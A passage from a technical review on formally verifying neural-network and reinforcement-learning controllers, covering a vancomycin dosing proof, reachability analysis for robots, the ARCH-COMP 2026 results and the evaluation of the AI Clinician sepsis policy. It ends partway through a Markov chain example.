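Developers can train a network so that a verifier is more likely to succeed, rather than train thousands of policies and then look for safe ones, as the colonoscopy team did. A common method, adversarial training, adds disturbed inputs to the training data one at a time, which protects the network mainly against those disturbances. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues push a whole set of disturbed inputs through the network at once and penalise the size of the set of outputs, so the network learns to respond similarly to similar inputs. Verifiers could then prove robustness for input disturbances up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning.

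Their method is designed for continuous actions, so an endoscope policy would have to output a turning speed instead of choosing from five actions. The method might then prevent failures in which a change of 0.18 in one square reverses the decision. But a small set of outputs shows only that the network is consistent. A policy that always turned upwards at full speed would have the smallest possible set of outputs, yet it would violate the rule about a bright top row at every point in the box.

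## Antibiotic dosing: from one safe dose to safety over unlimited time

The colonoscopy proofs each covered a single decision and left out what happened in the colon afterwards. Drug dosing is easier to follow over time, because a short equation can describe how the drug's level in the blood rises and falls after each dose. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) used such an equation to turn a property of one dose into a guarantee about any number of doses.

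The drug in this study is vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. High levels of the drug can damage the kidneys, and low levels can fail to cure the infection. The controller is a neural network that chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It was trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to copy the doses that a simple rule had chosen in a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days.

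The proof uses only the finished network, so it would also apply to a reinforcement learning policy that outputs one dose for each set of readings. If the policy drew its doses at random, the verifier would have to check every dose it might draw. Sirman and colleagues suggest that verifying a policy trained by reinforcement learning on existing data would be a more relevant use of their method.

### The peak of a single dose

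The one-compartment model treats the body as one well-mixed container. A swallowed drug enters the blood at a rate proportional to the amount still waiting to be absorbed, and leaves at a rate proportional to the amount in the blood. The concentration t hours after a dose D is

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the absorption rate, kₑ the elimination rate and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The two rates must differ, or the formula divides by zero. If kₐ is larger than kₑ, the fraction and the final bracket are both positive. If kₑ is larger, both are negative and the concentration is still positive. The explanation in *Vancomycert* has these signs the wrong way round, but the specification that the team actually verified handles both cases correctly.

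The concentration peaks when its rate of change is zero. That happens when kₑe^(−kₑt) = kₐe^(−kₐt), which gives

peak time = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ).

For an invented patient with kₐ = 1.0 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the concentration peaks after ln(10) / 0.9 ≈ 2.56 hours, at 0.774 × D/V. The factor 0.774 is the share of the dose in the blood at that moment. Some of the dose has already been eliminated, and the rest has not yet been absorbed.

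Now suppose that the limit is 20 mg/L and the patient's present level is 12 mg/L. The controller may give a dose D if

12 + 0.774 × D/50 ≤ 20,

so the largest safe dose is 8 × 50 / 0.774 ≈ 517 mg. This is slightly cautious, because the existing 12 mg/L falls while the new dose is rising. If the patient has fully absorbed the earlier doses, the true level after 517 mg peaks at about 17.7 mg/L.

### Why the rule covers any number of doses

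The present concentration plus the new dose's peak must stay at or below the limit. If the controller follows this rule at every dose, one can prove by induction that "the concentration is within the limit" is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

Suppose the level has stayed within the limit up to the moment of some dose, and call the level at that moment c. All the earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total never exceeds c plus that peak, which the rule keeps within the limit. The level is therefore still within the limit when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies to every later dose without calculating the levels in between.

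Many other tools calculate every level the system could reach, one step at a time. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) note that such tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

The induction fails if the patient takes a dose before the drug level from the previous dose has peaked. Suppose the invented patient starts with no drug in the blood and takes the largest permitted dose, about 1,292 mg. An hour later the level is 15.4 mg/L and still rising. The rule depends only on the present level, so it would allow another 296 mg, and the level would then peak at about 24.4 mg/L. The theorem therefore requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as the peak time. A 12-hour interval easily satisfies this for the invented patient.

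The theorem also has a gap for patients who have already received vancomycin. It uses the initial drug level to choose the first dose, but its running total includes only the controller's own doses. Adding the leftover drug to the total as a term that only decreases looks like a simple fix, and the induction then works as before.

### Two programs and a language between them

The team divided the proof between two programs. Marabou, a network verifier, checks that the network follows the dosing rule. It can handle only linear properties, and the drug equation contains exponentials. But once the patient's rates and volume are fixed, the peak is just a constant times the dose. For the invented patient, Marabou would have to check that

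c + 0.0155 × dose ≤ 20

for every level c from 0 to 20 mg/L and every combination of the other four inputs within their ranges.

Rocq, a proof assistant, handles the rest. People write the proof, and Rocq checks every step. The proof contains the drug equation, the peak time and the induction. It treats the network as an unknown function that never gives a negative dose and always follows the rule, so the proof holds for any controller with those two properties.

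The researchers write the network's property once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and definitions for Rocq. This makes Marabou and Rocq less likely to work on slightly different properties. According to Daggitt and colleagues, earlier unlimited-time proofs for neural controllers, including those in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025), relied on people to join the two parts on paper.

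The linear property given to Marabou uses rounded values for the exponentials at the peak, which are usually irrational, and Rocq proves that the true values lie between the rounded ones. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, but a counterexample to "at most 30" has to be strictly above 30. The team therefore used a stronger property, that the level stay strictly below the limit. No dose can achieve this for a patient exactly at the limit, so when the level is within 1% of the limit, the network instead has to propose less than 0.001 units, which the team counts as zero. A real controller would have to round such doses down to zero for the proof to apply.

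Daggitt and colleagues used the same division outside medicine, for a simulated car that a neural network steers through a crosswind. If the wind changes by at most 1 unit per timestep and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25, the car never leaves the road. They completed this proof in four proof assistants.

### What the team verified

Daggitt and colleagues report that Marabou returned "Yes" for the dosing network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They had included the specification in the network's training, a step that *Vancomycert* mentions but does not cover. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Neither paper gives a verification time, so it is unclear whether a hospital could run the check for each new patient.

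The Rocq proof holds for any positive, unequal rates, but Marabou's result holds only for the specific values used. The published file contains one set: kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, a volume of 10, a limit of 30 and an interval of 2, all without units. With these values, the drug level falls to less than 1% of its peak by the time the next dose is due. For the invented patient on 12-hourly doses, it falls only to 43%. So the build-up of drug from dose to dose, which the induction is designed to handle, hardly occurs in the case the team verified.

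The command printed in the companion paper also has the two rates swapped. This may be a misprint, but it matters which version Marabou checked, because the swap lowers the peak factor from 0.415 to 0.323, which would let the network give larger doses.

Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom without checking it, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the whole result. Daggitt and colleagues expect that verifiers will eventually produce proofs that a proof assistant can check. Vehicle already stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, which reveals whether the network has changed since verification. After retraining the network, a manufacturer would have to run Marabou again but could keep the Rocq proof, which would suit the change control plans that the FDA allows.

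### A model for swallowed drugs

The drug equation describes a drug taken by mouth, but doctors treat severe vancomycin-sensitive infections with intravenous doses. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* says the body absorbs vancomycin poorly after oral doses. The capsules treat certain gut infections and are not effective for other types, according to NDCList's *FDA Label for Vancomycin Hydrochloride*. The model therefore assumes a route that does not work for the infections the network is meant to treat. Sirman and colleagues say their method suits any oral drug, which describes their result more accurately.

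The model would need a second compartment as well as an injection in place of the absorption term. Pfizer gives average levels for patients who receive repeated one-hour infusions of 1 gram: about 63 mg/L at the end of an infusion, 23 mg/L two hours later and 8 mg/L eleven hours after the end. The level falls by about 40% an hour over the first two hours and by about 11% an hour over the next nine. In a one-compartment model, the hourly percentage would stay the same. The early drop is faster because the drug is also spreading from the blood into other tissues, which the second compartment would represent. This ordinary dose would also exceed a limit of 20 mg/L.

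### Uncertain patients and uncertain readings

The proof assumes that the controller knows the patient's rates and volume and that they stay constant. Vancomycin can break this assumption by damaging the kidneys, which remove it from the blood. If the invented patient's elimination rate fell from 0.1 to 0.02 per hour, the 517 mg dose would take the level to about 20.7 mg/L.

The theorem also assumes that the network receives the exact drug level at every decision. Vancomycin blood tests are "often infrequent and irregular", according to *Individualized Dosing Dynamics via Neural Eigen Decomposition* (2023). Patients in a Belgian trial had about five blood samples each over their whole treatment (Deschepper, 2026, *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion*). A controller that doses every 12 hours would often have to rely on an estimate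 of the drug level.

As with the insulin limit, developers can allow for these uncertainties by making the rule stricter. For example, a dose can never raise the level by more than D/V, the rise if the whole dose were in the blood at once. Replacing the factor 0.774 with 1 therefore covers every possible pair of rates, as long as the doses are still far enough apart. The table shows how each allowance would affect the invented patient.

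| What the rule allows for | Largest dose at a reading of 12 mg/L |
|---|---|
| Nothing; all values are exact | 517 mg |
| A volume as small as 40 litres | 413 mg |
| Any absorption and elimination rates | 400 mg |
| A reading up to 2 mg/L too low | 387 mg |
| All three uncertainties together | 240 mg |

The guarantee also holds only within the ranges that Marabou checked: ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre. Patients in the Belgian trial weighed between 41 and 141 kg. About one in ten had febrile neutropenia (a fever with too few neutrophils, a major type of white blood cell) or a similar infection with a weakened immune system. Many of these patients would have white cell counts below the checked range.

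### Enough drug to cure the infection

Like the insulin limits, the proved property does not protect against underdosing. The temperature and white cell equations, which describe how the patient responds to the drug, helped generate the training data but are not used in the proof. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network doses patients, because they wanted only to show that a trained network could meet the specification.

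Vancomycin works through prolonged exposure, not high peaks, as *Navigating Vancomycin and Acute Kidney Injury* explains. Doctors measure it as the area under the concentration curve over 24 hours, divided by the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria growing. The 2020 consensus guidelines recommend a ratio of 400 to 600, according to *Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations*. The Japanese *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin* found a lower risk of treatment failure above 400 and a higher risk of kidney injury above 600. If the bacteria stop growing at 1 mg/L, this target means an average concentration of about 17 to 25 mg/L.

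The invented patient could not reach that target under a limit of 20 mg/L. If the controller gives the largest permitted dose every 12 hours, the doses settle at about 798 mg. The body clears kₑ × V = 5 litres of blood per hour, so each dose adds 798 / 5 ≈ 160 to the area. Two doses a day give about 319, well below the target of 400, even with exact knowledge of the patient. The limit would have to be at least 25 mg/L, and every allowance in the table would raise it further.

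Better control of exposure may not be enough to protect the kidneys either. In the Belgian trial, 72.4% of patients reached the target on the third day when pharmacists set their doses using a drug model, compared with 47.3% under standard care. Kidney injury occurred in 9.1% of patients in each group. The trial had 155 patients, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and about four in five of them were also taking at least two other drugs that can harm the kidneys.

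A developer could add a minimum dose to the specification, such as at least 400 mg when the level is below 10 mg/L and the temperature is above 38 °C. Marabou could check this requirement because it is linear. Proving that the patient's exposure then reaches 400 would take another induction, with a lower bound on each dose's contribution. For that bound, the developer would need to know the fastest rate at which the patient might eliminate the drug, whereas the overdose proof must allow for the slowest.

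## Mobile robots: following the network and the machine together

The vancomycin proof did not require tracking the drug level from dose to dose, but a similar shortcut is rarely possible for a moving robot. The robot's next position depends on its speed and heading as well as the action the network chooses, and the new position changes what the network observes next. To prove that the robot will not hit anything, a verifier usually has to follow the network and the machine together, from every possible starting state at once.

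### Enclosing every possible path

Reachability analysis does this by calculating with sets of states. Suppose a wheeled robot starts somewhere in a square 20 centimetres wide, and its network chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds. The verifier repeats four steps:

1. It bounds the actions that the network could choose from any state in the current set, with the same methods that verify a network alone.
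2. It pushes these states and actions through the motion model to get a set that contains every state the robot could reach before the next decision.
3. It checks whether this set overlaps an obstacle.
4. If not, it takes the possible states at the next decision as the new starting set.

If 30 rounds pass without an overlap, no run from the starting square can hit the obstacle within six seconds. The second step has to include the motion between decisions, because a robot travelling at 1 metre a second covers 20 centimetres from one decision to the next and could hit a thin post between two positions that are both clear.

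The calculated set is nearly always larger than the true one, so an overlap may be a false alarm. Splitting the starting set can often show whether it is, as it can when verifying a network alone.

Manganaris and colleagues also describe Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, which works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force the robot into one of them. The traditional calculation uses a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a robot with four state variables needs 100 million points and one with twelve needs 10²⁴, so most research on neural controllers computes forwards from the starting states instead.

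### How the error grows

A robot moving along a line shows why forward analysis is difficult. Let x be its position, and let the controller choose the movement u = −0.5x. The next position is x + u, so each decision takes the robot halfway to zero.

If x is between 0 and 1, u is between −0.5 and 0. A verifier that treats x and u as independent adds the two ranges and gets −0.5 to 1. But the robot could reach −0.5 only by starting at x = 0 and applying u = −0.5, which the controller outputs only at x = 1. The next round starts from this wider range and adds more impossible combinations.

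| Decisions | Range if x and u are independent | Width | True range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 to 1.25 | 2.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 |

After ten decisions, the calculated width is about 58, while the true width is 0.001. The robot is almost at its target, but the verifier cannot rule out a collision anywhere nearby.

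The shape of the sets causes a similar problem, known as the wrapping effect. If a square set of positions turns by 45 degrees, an upright box around it has to be 1.41 times as wide. If each box replaces the set before the next turn, the box after ten turns is 32 times as wide as the original square, even if the true set never grows.

### Keeping the state and the action connected

The remedy is to write x and u in terms of the same unknown. Let x = 0.5 + 0.5z, with z between −1 and 1. Then u = −0.25 − 0.25z, and x + u = 0.25 + 0.25z, which gives the true range of 0 to 0.5.

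A straight line only approximates a real network, so the tool adds an interval that covers the difference between them. A polynomial with such an error interval is called a Taylor model. The intervals still accumulate, but much more slowly than in the table.

Better polynomials take more computation. A cubic in 13 variables, enough for a drone's twelve state variables and time, can have 560 terms, and a cubic in 73 variables can have 70,300. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) keeps only the linear terms and some that also involve time, which suits graphics processors. It also passes the linear expression from the motion model to the network and back. Earlier tools that combined the same two techniques typically converted the expression to a plain interval between the two, which loses the connection between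 x and u.

Shen and Chou compared their tool with immrax, which they ran with plain intervals, on a model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Immrax was slightly faster, but it returned an infinitely large set in up to 95% of trials.

### Navigation policies on real robots

Verifying a few consecutive decisions is easier than verifying a whole journey. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) did this for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network has nine inputs, made up of seven laser distance readings and the direction and distance of the target. It has two layers of 16 units and chooses between moving forward, turning 30 degrees left and turning 30 degrees right. The team used three reinforcement learning algorithms to train 780 policies, all of which succeeded in at least 96%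 of training runs.

The verifier Marabou first searched for situations in which the robot would drive into an obstacle even though it had room to turn. It found them for 752 of the policies. Most of these queries took seconds.

The team also looked for endless loops, in which the robot keeps turning and never moves. This required a model of how the laser readings change. Without a map, nobody can calculate what the robot will see after driving forward, but turning on the spot is simple to model. The laser beams are 30 degrees apart, so after a turn six of the seven readings shift by one place and one is new. A full circle takes twelve turns, so the verifier has to analyse twelve linked copies of the network. These queries usually took hours, and about 29% reached the 12-hour limit.

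Only two of the 780 policies satisfied all six properties. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that policies the verifier, Marabou, had rejected did misbehave. A faster search, which follows the network's gradients towards a violation, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found. The two policies that satisfied every property could still fail later in a journey, because none of the queries covers the robot driving from place to place.

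Even when every policy fails verification, the verifier can still show where each one is safe. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) chose the five best of more than 250 policies for a simple simulated navigation task. None collided in 100 trials, but verification found unsafe inputs for all five. They then divided the inputs into regions and ran a shield, which replaces unsafe actions, only where the verifier had not proved the policy safe. Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors.

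A shield that checked every action made the computation 31 to 40 times slower than the policy alone. Exempting the regions proved safe reduced this to 13 to 22 times. The team repeated the experiment on a robot navigation task, where the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. To save time, they used sampling instead of formal verification to decide which regions were safe in that task, so the guarantee is statistical.

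*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied closed-loop reachability to a physical underwater robot, the BlueROV2, whose policy steers it into a docking cage in a water tank. An existing tool, POLAR, took 128.5 seconds per calculation on average, and its error grew so fast that almost every starting set looked unsafe. The team stopped approximating ReLU units that were certain to be on or off, which cut the time to 6.7 seconds and tightened the reachable sets.

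From some starting sets, the enclosure alternately widened and narrowed but stayed clear of the cage, while from others it expanded quickly until it touched the cage. Dong and colleagues counted the latter sets as unsafe, although the robot might have docked from them without a collision. They ran the physical robot only from starts that had passed.

They also combined the results for 500 sampled starts, weighted by how often each kind of start occurs, to estimate overall reliability. Each start counted as safe was proved safe, but the overall figure is statistical. The estimate was low, which they attribute to training that rewarded fast docking and ignored safety. The method also needs a complete model of the robot's motion through the water.

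### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that analyse whole control systems, whereas VNN-COMP tests tools on networks alone. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems with neural controllers. It names reinforcement learning as the training method in only two, robot navigation and spacecraft docking. Most of the other networks learned by imitation. The table shows the results of three of the tools on the problems that best reveal their limits.

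| Problem | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 30 | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 50 | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |
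| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | Proved for a smaller starting set | Not proved | No result |

The navigation robot has to drive around a square obstacle and reach its goal in six seconds. CORA completed the proof about 180 times faster for the policy trained with Wendl and colleagues' set-based method than for the policy with ordinary training. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting square into 640 pieces for the policy with ordinary training, compared with 25 for the set-trained policy.

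Problems with few state variables can still be hard to verify. The docking policy has only four, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and no tool has proved that it keeps to the limit for the full range of starting speeds. CORA's computed reachable set grew explosively, although simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of starting speeds was halved. The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so verifying ten seconds of motion takes 500 rounds of calculation. CORA proved this case for a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of the four dimensions, or 2.6% of the original volume.

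Verification tools can give different results for the same system because they model it differently. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into its target range in time, but immrax found a run that misses it. In the benchmark, the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds, while immrax models it as updating continuously. A manufacturer therefore has to show that the timing in the proof matches the timing on the robot.

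No network had more than about a thousand units, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools did some calculations faster than in 2025 but solved essentially the same problems.

### Reachable sets in training and planning

Developers can also use the reachable sets during training. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) recalculate the sets at every training step and penalise policies whose sets are large or overlap an obstacle. The method uses no separate reward from the environment, so it is not ordinary reinforcement learning. In simulation, it produced a policy that steers a vehicle past two obstacles in 24 steps and another that flies a simplified quadrotor with six state variables for 20 steps. A fast verifier could prove both safe.

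Shen and Chou make the calculation fast enough to use while a robot is moving. Their planner compares many possible sequences of actions and avoids those whose reachable sets are large or touch a forbidden area. On a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped object across a table, it replanned about ten times a second. The guarantees apply to a motion model that another network learned from data. The hardware test was a demonstration without measured success rates.

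The tool's largest example is a group of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables. It calculated two seconds of motion in 0.2 seconds, and the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. This is evidence about large motion models more than about learned policies, since the description of the test mentions no neural controller.

Long runs are still difficult to verify. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon to five times its original length for a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the median volume of the sets rose from 1.9 to 18.6 times the sampled volume. This median excludes sets that became infinite, which happened in 42% of the runs. Splitting the starting sets into eight reduced the median to 6.2 times the sampled volume and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24%.

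### Certificates for unlimited time

In one experiment by Chaudhury and colleagues, a reachable set gave a safety guarantee with no time limit. The set calculated for step 23 lay entirely inside the set for step 22, so every state in the earlier set leads back into it and the vehicle can never leave. The earlier set was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal was a square with sides of 1 unit. The vehicle is therefore guaranteed to stay near the goal, but not necessarily in it.

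A barrier function describes such an invariant with a formula. It assigns a number B(x) to each state and has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) is zero or less at every starting state.
- B(x) is above zero at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) is zero or less, it is still zero or less after the next step.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the robot approaches its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. For the controller that halves x, V = x² works because each step reduces it to 0.25x². The barrier B = x² − 1 proves that a robot that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. A verifier has to check these conditions for only one step from every state in the region, and the result then holds for unlimited time.

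Such a formula is hard to guess for a complicated robot, so researchers often train a second network to serve as V or B. The verifier then analyses the controller, the motion model and the certificate as one large calculation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN does this. The verifier bounds the quantity that must stay positive or negative, splitting the region as it does for a network alone.

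The Lyapunov condition is hardest to prove close to the target, where V barely falls. At x = 0.001 in the example, V falls by less than a millionth, an amount the verifier's error can easily exceed. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) therefore excludes a small region around the target from the check. The proof then shows that the system enters this region and stays there, but not that it settles exactly on the target.

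### Training, checking and retraining

A certificate network that meets the conditions on its training data may break them elsewhere. Many methods therefore alternate between training and verification:

1. Developers train the certificate, and often the controller with it, on sampled states. They penalise every state at which a condition fails.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
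3. If it finds one, the developers add this counterexample to the training data and train again.
4. They stop when the verifier proves the conditions everywhere, or when they run out of time.

Only the final check counts as proof, and the cycle may never reach it. Manganaris and colleagues give two reasons a learned certificate can fail. The training data may have missed some states, which counterexamples can correct, or the network may be too simple to represent any valid certificate, in which case the developers need a different network. Chaudhury and colleagues note that it is unclear which points to add in each round and how many. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the robot is unsafe, because a certificate of another form may exist.

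A quick search for counterexamples before running the verifier can save time. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) looks for the largest region in which a certificate holds. It runs a gradient search on each candidate size first, and the verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks only the candidates for which the search finds no counterexample. The verifier is still necessary, since a similar search missed a third of the collision violations in the Turtlebot results.

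### The missing model of the camera

All these methods need a formula that links the robot's state to the network's inputs. For a laser sensor, simple geometry gives a close approximation, because each reading is the distance to the nearest surface in one direction. No exact formula gives every pixel of a camera image from the robot's state, because the pixels also depend on the light, dirt on the lens and the clothes of anyone walking past. With a camera, reachability analysis therefore fails at its first step, because the verifier cannot compute which images the camera might produce from the current set of states.

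Researchers can replace the camera with something simpler, but each replacement adds an assumption to the proof.

| Replacement for the camera | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| A limit on the error in the position estimated from the image | The error never exceeds the limit |
| A geometric model that projects a few known shapes, such as lane markings, onto the image | Nothing else in the image affects the network |
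| A second network that generates images from the robot's state and a few numbers for conditions such as lighting | It can generate every image that the real camera could produce |
| Measured probabilities of each kind of perception error | The test images represent real use, and the model captures how errors in successive images are related |

The easiest assumption to use is a limit on the sensor's error. Daggitt and colleagues assumed one for the position sensor of their simulated car. In the halving example, suppose the camera's estimate of x is wrong by at most 0.1. The next position is then 0.5x plus or minus 0.05, so a robot that starts within 0.1 of zero always stays within 0.1. The proof takes one line, but it is harder to show that the camera's error never exceeds 0.1.

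That limit has to come from test images. If the error stays within it on 3,000 independent images, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one image in 1,000 exceeds it. A robot that processes ten images a second could still exceed the limit every 100 seconds. If every such error were dangerous, demonstrating a target of one failure in 10 million hours would require about a trillion test images with no error above the limit.

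Falsification needs less from the model. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method by Dreossi and colleagues for self-driving cars that combine learned perception with a conventional controller. The method first looks for perception errors that would make the controller fail, then searches for images that cause those errors, and uses the results to improve the next search.

Even with a good model of the camera, current robot policies would be far larger than the systems in these proofs. The largest ARCH-COMP controllers take twelve inputs, whereas a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, contains 150,528 numbers, and many robots have more than one camera.

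Manganaris and colleagues note that leading policies also increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which current verifiers often cannot handle. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and runs its network several times to turn the noise into an action. To bound a single decision, a verifier would have to follow all of those runs for every image and every starting noise it needs to cover.

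## Sepsis treatment: computing the probability of harm

Some sepsis patients die whatever their doctors do, so no treatment can guarantee safety in the way that a reachability proof can show a robot will not hit an obstacle. A model checker can instead calculate the probability of death or another harm under a given policy. The calculation is exact for a given table of the probabilities that patients move from one condition to another. Researchers estimate that table from hospital records because it can't be derived from physical laws.

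In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids to restore blood volume, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels, to raise blood pressure. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, and too much can also damage them. Doctors disagree about the right doses.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the best-known attempt to learn these doses, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained a policy on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and grouped blocks with similar readings into 750 clusters, which became the states. Combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor gave 25 possible treatments.

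For each patient state and treatment, the team counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. An algorithm then used these counts and rewards to find the policy with the highest expected return. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. On records from 128 other intensive-care units, the policy scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9.

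The doctors' score follows directly from what happened to their patients. The policy's score is harder to estimate, because the patients received the doctors' doses. The team used importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's advice. A patient's weight is

w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × …,

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s, and β(a|s) is how often the doctors chose it there. Suppose the policy always picks one treatment, and the doctors picked the same one half the time. Each match then doubles the patient's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. A typical stay has about 13 blocks, so only one patient in 8,192 would match throughout.

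To keep every patient in the calculation, the team assumed that the policy takes its preferred treatment 99% of the time and splits the other 1% evenly among the remaining 24. Patients who received a treatment other than the preferred one still count for very little. If doctors chose that treatment 20% of the time, for example, the patient's weight falls by a factor of 480.

### Criticism of the evaluation

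A few months earlier, three of the AI Clinician's researchers had helped write a warning about such methods, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. In that paper, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar policy on the same database. On average, only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and those patients stayed for 3.7 blocks instead of 13. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

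The patients whose treatment matches a policy can also be unusually healthy. In one version of the evaluation, a policy of never giving either drug appeared to beat all the others. Only patients who received neither drug match that policy, and doctors tend to leave patients untreated when they are less ill.

The advice itself was unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched a policy's advice even when the policy was random or never treated anyone, largely because sicker patients receive higher doses. The same pattern is a popular argument for policies like the AI Clinician, and the AI Clinician paper had reported it too.

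Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the AI Clinician because a no-drug policy had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models its developers built. They also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within one block, so the record may show the drug alongside normal pressure. A policy could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them.

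A month later, the developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that their policy does not share this bias because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This reasonably answers the criticism that the policy merely withholds treatment, but a policy can prescribe plenty of drugs and still get its score from a small, unusual group of patients.

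They also simulated patients under the doctors' own policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This shows that the table reproduces the care it was built from, but it is little evidence about how well the table predicts the effects of treatments that doctors seldom chose. In 237 of the 750 states, the AI Clinician recommended a treatment that patients had received at most 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

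Researchers still face the same evaluation problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) assessed a learned policy for stroke treatment on 44,894 patients. After weighting, these patients provided as much information as 93.6 equally weighted patients, or 0.21% of the total. Scores also depend on the choice of reward. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) found 17,182 policies for ventilator settings that scored well, but 44% of them did poorly when the team changed the balance between short-term and final rewards.

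Clinical testing of such policies is at an early stage. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. Some researchers have tested how doctors respond to the policies' advice, which would come under the rules for decision support if a company sold it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's suggestions for 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared critical-care doctors' choices with experts' ratings of each treatment. Such experiments can show whether advice changes prescriptions, but they cannot show whether it improves patient survival.

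### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking takes the table of transition probabilities as given and calculates what follows from it, without reweighting past patients. Once a policy fixes the treatment in every state, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, like the one PRISM analysed for the delivery vehicle.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives an example with four states: a starting state, an intermediate state, survival and death. There are two possible treatments at the start:

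- Under treatment A, the patient survives with probability 0.3 and moves to the intermediate state with probability 0.7.
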